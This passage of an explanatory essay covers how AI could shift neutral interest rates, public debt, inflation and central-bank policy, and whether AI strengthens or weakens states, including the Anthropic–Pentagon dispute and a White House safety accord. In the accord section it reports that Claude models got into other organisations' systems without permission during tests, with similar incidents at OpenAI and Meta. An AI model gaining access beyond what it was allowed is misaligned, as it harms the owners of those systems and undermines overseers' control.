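where ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against that income, so lenders can charge more.

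If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a neutral rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. With growth of 10 per cent and inflation of 2 per cent, the central bank would have to set its rate at about 13 per cent to avoid overheating the economy. It would still have control and plenty of room to cut rates in a recession.

However, g is consumption growth, and AI could raise output much faster than it raises most people's spending. The Minneapolis Fed notes that technology makes up about 15 per cent of American output but only 7 per cent of consumption.

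A falling labour share could even lower the neutral rate. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers spend all their income and owners of capital save much of theirs. Suppose owners spend 40 a year on consumption and new machines, and workers get 60 per cent of all income. Workers' spending becomes income for others, who spend part of it again, until total income reaches 40 / 0.40 = 100. If automation cuts workers' share to 57 per cent and owners spend no more, total income falls to 40 / 0.43 ≈ 93.

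If the central bank in the model holds the real interest rate fixed, output falls by 7 per cent, in an economy that could have produced 10 per cent more at full employment. Output falls because firms, in cutting their own costs, together reduce their customers' incomes. If the central bank instead sets whatever rate full employment requires, the economy booms. That rate rises at first, because firms invest heavily, and later falls below where it started. If it falls far enough below zero, the central bank cannot set it, because savers can hold cash instead of accepting a large negative return.

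Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative. They also accept that AI could increase demand if it speeds up scientific discovery, because owners who expected fast growth would spend and invest more.

### What high rates would do to government debt

To keep its debt from growing faster than the economy, a government needs a budget surplus, before paying interest, of roughly

debt × (real interest rate − growth rate).

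The table assumes a debt equal to one year's output and the same ρ of 1 per cent.

| | Growth (%) | Real interest rate (%) | Surplus needed (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, γ = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast growth, γ = 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Fast growth, γ = 2 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Slow growth at home, fast growth abroad | 2 | 11 | 9 |

High interest rates don't harm a government's finances if growth keeps pace, as in the second row. But they are ruinous if people's desire to borrow rises much faster than growth, or if a country pays the world's interest rate without sharing in the world's growth.

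The transition could also be difficult. A promise to pay €100 of today's purchasing power in ten years is worth €74 now at a real interest rate of 3 per cent, but only €35 at 11 per cent. Banks and pension funds that own government bonds would suffer such losses as soon as investors came to expect the higher rates. A government that had borrowed for thirty years at a fixed rate would be protected from higher rates for a while, but one that had borrowed for two years would soon have to refinance at them, perhaps before the extra growth arrived.

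### Do markets expect any of this?

Interest rates should therefore rise before the growth arrives. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that rates can for this reason help forecast AI. People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill everyone. Either belief, if enough investors held it, would raise long-term real rates today. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either AI with one of these effects was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

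Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents one reply, that the value of a future dollar depends on the kind of economic growth. An extra dollar will be worth less to people if growth means more of the goods they already have, but it could be worth more if growth means a cure for a disease that nobody can treat today, and people would save for that. People who expect to lose their jobs also have a reason to save. An investor who thinks markets are wrong may do little to correct them, since a bet on rising rates could take years to pay off and would be worthless if AI killed everyone.

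Interest rates in 2026 are far below 11 per cent. The average American 30-year mortgage cost 6.66 per cent in late August, only slightly more than a year earlier. Even if investors expect inflation of just 2 per cent, the real rate is below 5 per cent, and part of that covers the lender's costs and risks. Share prices of AI companies, however, have risen quickly. The simplest explanation is that investors expect these companies to earn a great deal without the whole economy growing several times faster.

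Investors may be underestimating AI. Warsh (2026) observed in *In Our Time* that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists predicted a couple of years earlier. This weakens the case that low interest rates in 2023 reflected a good forecast of the technology, although the economy has not yet grown fast enough to prove investors wrong about growth.

### Does AI lower inflation or raise it?

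Warsh had argued that AI would make production more efficient, so the economy could grow without higher inflation and the Federal Reserve might be able to cut rates. Several of his colleagues disagree. In February, Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate modestly because of higher productivity, and he warned that data centres could push up electricity prices. This put him at odds with the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026).

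Alberto Musalem, who runs the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, makes the most careful version of the argument in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026). He explains that a short burst of productivity growth mostly cuts costs, which lowers inflation. If people expect the growth to last, they spend and invest in advance, which can raise inflation by more than the lower costs reduce it. The promise of AI has the same effect, since investors are already richer and companies are already building, but most of the extra output is still to come.

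His staff estimated a 25 per cent probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026. Such periods are hard to recognise while they are happening, as John Williams of the New York Fed also stressed in Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026).

Optimists point to the late 1990s, when the Federal Reserve recognised that computers were raising productivity and did not raise rates despite fast growth. Musalem replies that the Fed did not cut rates for that reason either. It kept its rate above 5 per cent while underlying inflation fell from about 3 per cent towards 2.

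Fornaro and Wolf add a reason for early inflation that is unrelated to data centres. In their example, the workers' share of income falls by a twentieth, from 60 to 57 per cent. When output per worker has risen by 2 per cent, real wages must be about 3 per cent below their starting level for firms to keep everyone employed. Employers seldom cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise faster than pay. Once output per worker has risen by 10 per cent, real wages are about 4.5 per cent above their starting level and this source of inflation has gone.

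So far the evidence favours those who expected AI to raise prices first. The latest figures available to Fed Chairman Warsh in August put annual American inflation at 3.7 per cent, against a target of 2 per cent, though AI was only one cause. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, as data centres competed for chips. Many policymakers then signalled support for further rate rises. The Minneapolis Fed said in August that lower inflation from AI was possible but "not yet evident".

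Cheaper production may eventually hold prices down, and Musalem's advice allows for that. A central bank that waits for proof of higher productivity can still cut rates, only a little late. If it cuts early and the productivity gains never come, it has to bring down inflation that has built up over years, as the Federal Reserve did after the 1970s.

### What is full employment if the jobs don't come back?

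American law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices. Many other central banks, including the European Central Bank, put price stability first. In practice, maximum employment means the highest level the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. If machines did almost all work more cheaply than people, that level could be very low, and the Federal Reserve could meet its mandate with most adults out of work.

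Barr describes such a "jobless boom" as possible, though he thinks gradual adoption fits the evidence better. On 16 November, Warsh also described a future with strong growth but unemployment that stays above the level normally consistent with full employment, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

Barr mainly argues that interest rates can fix a shortage of spending but not structural unemployment, which remains even when demand is strong. Policymakers may not be able to tell which they face. Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 8 per cent. If the cause is weak spending, a central bank that does nothing leaves people jobless needlessly, but if machines have permanently replaced the workers, cutting rates mainly raises prices.

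Inflation normally helps a central bank judge whether lower interest rates would cure unemployment, because inflation falls when spending is too weak. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation can raise inflation while causing unemployment that lower rates would cure, so this test could fail.

One proposal is for governments to subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour, which would lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. Only a legislature can do that, and it would cost the government money just as the wage tax base was shrinking.

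Warsh has asked a task force to study AI's effect on productivity and jobs. Its leaders, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. They know the technology well, but all three have ties to companies that would benefit from cheap borrowing. Warsh says their recommendations will not affect current rate decisions.

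### When the government needs the money

A government that loses wage taxes faster than it can replace them has to borrow more, and its central bank can make that borrowing cheaper. If the neutral rate were 11 per cent and the central bank held the real rate at 3 per cent, a government with debt equal to a year's output would eventually save 8 per cent of output a year in interest. But keeping the rate that low would overheat the economy and make inflation accelerate.

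Buying the government's bonds with newly created reserves does not avoid this cost. The central bank pays interest on reserves, so the state has only swapped long-term debt for overnight debt. The state saves money only if the central bank also keeps the overnight rate low.

The government pays no interest on the cash it prints, but printing cash raises little. If the public holds cash worth 5 per cent of output, and the economy grows by 10 per cent with inflation of 2 per cent, people need about 12 per cent more cash each year. The government can therefore print and spend cash worth 0.6 per cent of output. In the earlier calculation for the EU, a fall in labour's share to 10 per cent left a gap of about 7.3 per cent of output. Filling it by printing cash would increase the amount in circulation by nearly 150 per cent in a year. Prices would probably more than double, and people would rush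 to get rid of the currency.

Governments have pressed central banks into this role before. From 1942 the Federal Reserve kept the rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 per cent to help pay for the war. It did not fully regain control of rates until 1951, although consumer prices had risen by about 14 per cent in 1947 alone.

President Trump wanted lower interest rates in 2026, but the Federal Reserve held them steady in June because of inflation, according to a headline in the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). That dispute was not about lost wage taxes, and a government that could not pay pensions without the central bank's help would press it much harder.

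### Owning AI and importing it

Fornaro and Wolf's model has no foreign trade, so what follows is reasoning from the mechanisms above, not a published result. A country that owns AI companies receives profits from abroad, which support its currency and tax revenue. Its central bank would mainly have to worry about overheating.

A country that imports AI could lose the same jobs while the profits went to people who spend them elsewhere. Demand would weaken, which calls for lower interest rates. But investors could earn more in the countries where AI was booming, so if the importing country's central bank cut rates, its currency would fall. If imported AI made up 20 per cent of firms' costs and was priced in dollars, a 10 per cent rise in the dollar would add 2 per cent to those costs. The weaker currency would help exporters, including any whose workers still compete with the machines.

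The exchange rate would therefore replace wages as one of the main ways an importer's central bank influences prices. The bank could still bring inflation down by raising interest rates to strengthen the currency, but it would have to do so with unemployment already high, and the timing could depend on decisions in Washington.

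## Does AI strengthen states or weaken them?

A government can tax profits more heavily or keep its currency in use only if its officials can carry out its decisions and people will obey them. Some writers expect AI to weaken governments by arming their rivals, while others expect it to make governments far too strong. A gloomier view is that governments will stay strong but no longer need the people they govern.

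### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that people are free only where the state and society are both strong. A state too weak to keep order or enforce contracts is an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. One that nobody can resist is a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries lie in a narrow corridor between the two, and they stay there only while the power of voters, courts and newspapers roughly matches that of officials. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Samuel Hammond mostly forecast a weaker state in his own essays.

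AI could move states towards despotism by giving them better information. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they register births and demand company accounts. AI could analyse camera footage and payments in real time, allowing officials to punish offences they now miss. Suppose the fine for rolling slowly through a stop sign is €200 and police catch one offender in 100, so the expected fine per offence is €2. If cameras catch every offender, the expected fine rises to €200, making the law a hundred times harsher even though parliament has not voted to change it.

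In a similar case, Tesla's self-driving software had learned from human drivers to roll through empty junctions, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in automatic enforcement, which might embarrass legislatures into repealing laws that were never meant to be enforced every time.

AI could also concentrate power inside the government. Thousands of clerks and inspectors now use their own judgement, and some will refuse an improper order or tell a journalist about it. If one AI system makes all the decisions these officials now make, whoever sets its instructions controls all of those decisions.

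The opposite failure happens if AI spreads faster among citizens and companies than among officials. People could use it to invent identities or build financial structures too complicated for inspectors to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners could produce more activity than any agency can track. Private groups could also use AI to organise themselves better than the government does, for trade or insurrection. These risks add fraud and violence to Hammond's earlier argument about falling transaction costs.

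Bullock and colleagues do not predict which failure is more likely. A country could suffer from both if, for example, its government tracked every car in the capital while its courts took five years to decide a lawsuit.

### What AI has done for public offices so far

AI has helped tax offices most clearly by detecting undeclared property and fraud. In a trial in nine French départements, software searched aerial photographs for swimming pools, which raise a property's taxable value. It found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, which brought in about €10 million. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year, though its staff might have recovered some of that without it.

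Acting on AI's findings has proved harder. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which Taha Barwahwala and colleagues used a model to look for sham companies in an Indian state's tax records. Such companies exist only on paper and help real ones to evade tax. Inspectors who visited the suspects confirmed that the model was usually right. But the inspections did not significantly increase the number of companies the tax department struck off or the money it recovered, compared with a random group of suspects that nobody inspected. The department had no clear procedure for following up the model's warnings.

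Office work shows a similar gap. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department's own trial found no solid evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. Today's models are far better, but a better model would not have made the Indian tax department follow up its warnings.

Automation can also direct enforcement at the wrong people. The American tax office audits recipients of a credit for low-paid workers unusually often, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to process. Bullock and colleagues hope that more capable AI will examine rich people's complicated returns instead. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.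 The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Society did push back, but only after the courts had mostly sided with the tax office for years.

AI has already overloaded some agencies. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, found that one scientist had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. It suspected that people were using AI tools to produce some large batches of applications, and limited each lead researcher to six a year. Judges have received hundreds of filings that cite cases AI made up. Simpler software can do as much damage. When the American communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million sent by one college student.

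The research agency could solve its problem by limiting applications because applicants want its money. A court or a benefits tribunal has to hear everyone with a valid claim, so it will need more judges or better software.

### Drones and the protection of distance

Stephen Sims thinks AI threatens governments mainly through violence. His essay in The New Atlantis, *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, starts with two attacks in June 2025. Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks, drove them into Russia and struck bombers as far away as Siberia. AI had learned to recognise the bombers from photographs of an old one in a Ukrainian museum. Twelve days later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before its bombing campaign.

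Distance used to protect large countries. Napoleon's army wore itself out crossing Russia, and governments could assume that power stations and air bases far from the border were safe. Drones carried in shipping containers remove much of that protection, and Sims points out that rebels and terrorists can afford such drones.

Sims expects weak states to lose control of whole regions that maps will still show as theirs. Warlords might keep order there, or companies backed by a great power, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed much of what is now Canada. Strong states would respond by registering everyone in their territory, hardening their borders and scanning messages for signs of discontent. Sims compares these states to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which lost much of Europe but became more centralised. He accepts that liberals who call the result a police state "will be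 right", though he offers all this as a thought experiment.

Both of his examples were operations by states with large intelligence services, and Ukraine's took about a year and a half to prepare. They are good evidence that a smaller state can now hurt a bigger one, but weak evidence about what rebels can do.

Myanmar is a better test. After the 2021 coup, resistance groups fitted cheap commercial drones with explosives, which helped them drive the army out of much of the country. The army then bought drones and jamming equipment in bulk, much of it from China, and in 2025 it retook some of the territory it had lost. This partly supports Sims, because the army had a foreign supplier and more money than the rebels, and a government without either might not have recovered.

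His forecast for strong states is less convincing, because drones don't make mass surveillance necessary. A government can protect a few hundred important sites with nets, jammers and concrete without reading anybody's messages, though it may want mass surveillance for other reasons.

### Technology companies as rivals and partners

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer describes a "technopolar" world in which a few technology companies hold powers that used to belong to states. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX. It kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage near Crimea so it could attack Russian ships, Musk refused, and Bremmer says even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

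Bremmer also describes how states fought back, with American bans on chip exports and Chinese control over technology firms. Some Silicon Valley leaders then stopped trying to escape the state and tried to take it over. He wrote this in 2025, when Musk was dismissing federal employees on President Trump's behalf. He feared that companies and government would fuse into a system as open to abuse as China's surveillance state, with fewer checks.

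Musk left his government role that May, and the alliance faltered in June when he and Trump quarrelled. Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then took it back within hours. Each man could seriously harm the other, which fits Bremmer's picture of rival powers better than his picture of a captured state. The Pentagon had also reduced its dependence on Musk's goodwill in Ukraine by signing a contract for Starlink there in 2023.

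AI companies need governments even more than a satellite company does. Their data centres need land and planning permission, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. The companies also need chips, which governments can stop at the border, and courts to enforce their contracts. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and power, but many developers built in Johor instead, just across the water in Malaysia. A government can therefore block a data centre without controlling the service, which can still reach its residents from a neighbouring country.

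An AI company depends on the country that hosts its data centres for air defence as well as electricity. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test of whether a government can compel an AI company is still in the courts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

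As talks broke down in early 2026, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. Instead they declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon based its two designations of Anthropic on separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The other designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

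The majority of a federal appeals court thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

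On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Based on that record, Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

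So far the government has shut Anthropic out of military work but has not obtained a version of Claude without limits. Both sides could withstand this outcome. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), ten thousand times the value of the contract. A company that depended on defence work would probably have given in. The technology lobby group CCIA worries about such companies, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves every contractor less certain of what counts as a risk.

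Anthropic resisted by suing, and no law had ordered it to supply an unrestricted model, so the case doesn't show that AI companies can defy the state. If Congress passed such a law, the company would have to comply, win in court or break the law in a country where it has its offices, staff and bank accounts.

### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an agreement with the same government, as did leaders from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack other systems.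 An internal team should check that this works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

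| What each company agreed to | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for its technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

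The auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. An executive order in June had also relied on voluntary cooperation. It asked companies to give the government early access to new models, and the administration cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

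The accord shows that a president can bring together the heads of rival companies and get public promises from them, which later included deadlines. It is poor evidence of whether he could make them do something expensive, because a company that misses a deadline will be embarrassed but not fined. The accord also doesn't prove that Washington is too weak to regulate AI, because Washington did not try. The government used a national security law against Anthropic over contract terms, but it chose to rely on promises for safety.

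### States that no longer need their people

Neither episode reveals much about how a government would treat its citizens if AI made it rich. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that rulers who get their income from AI will lose interest in the population, as some rulers with oil have. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that does not assume rulers are selfish. In their account, companies and agencies replace people with AI one step at a time, each step saves money, and people end up with little influence over institutions that used to depend on them.

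Suppose a child's schooling costs the government €100,000 and raises the taxes she later pays by €150,000. The government gains €50,000 even if its ministers don't care about her. If AI reduces the extra tax to €30,000, the government loses €70,000, and her schooling depends on the ministers' goodwill or their fear of voters.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich countries built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolution and partly because they needed healthy soldiers and educated workers. If machines supply production and military strength, elites will have less reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Van Noort suggesting that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. A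 strike would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work, and robot police would not refuse orders to break it up, as human officers might.

Dorrell warns in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that a state funded by a few AI companies may respond to them and not to the public. Ireland is a mild precedent. Ten corporate groups pay more than half of its corporate tax, and its government spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion, until the EU's highest court ordered it to collect the money in 2024.

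Evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries as far back as 1800 and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil or minerals had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, so rulers who don't need taxes may still pay to keep their citizens content.

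AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because an economy run by AI might need very few human workers or soldiers. Norway still needed teachers, builders and soldiers after it struck oil, and most Norwegians went on earning wages and paying tax.

Pensioners are the best counterexample to Drago and Laine's argument. They do little paid work, yet pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich democracies, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. The argument therefore depends on elections no longer constraining governments. That could happen if AI replaced the officials and soldiers who would refuse to help cancel an election. But taxes on wages are still a main source of revenue in 2026, so voters have time to claim a share of AI income by law while governments still need their taxes.

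### Why countries will fare differently

The United States and China have the most control over AI because most leading AI companies are based there. Either government can tax those companies' profits at home and threaten to cancel their contracts, cut off their chips or detain their executives. Bremmer writes that technology firms in China already serve the Communist Party's goals. People in both countries have more reason to fear a government that becomes too strong, or too close to a few companies, than one that collapses.

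Countries that import AI, including most of Europe, send much of the profit abroad and depend on services that someone else can switch off. Carvalho imagines AI companies cutting off whole countries in a dispute. A small version may have happened in 2025, when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court itself. An importer can keep a free model on its own servers as a fallback, and the best free models are only months behind the leading ones. Rich importers also have working courts and tax offices, so they are more at risk of dependence than of disorder.

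States with weak administrations could gain the most from cheap expertise, because they have so little of their own. In one Ghanaian municipality, researchers gave some tax collectors tablets with maps showing each property's location. Those collectors delivered 27 per cent more bills than their colleagues and raised about twice as much money. The tablets solved the main problem, which was finding the houses. In the Indian test, the main problem was the tax department, and an accurate model made little difference. A government in that position may find it easier to buy cameras from abroad than to get its own offices to act on the footage, whereas a rebel group can buy drones and use them the same week.
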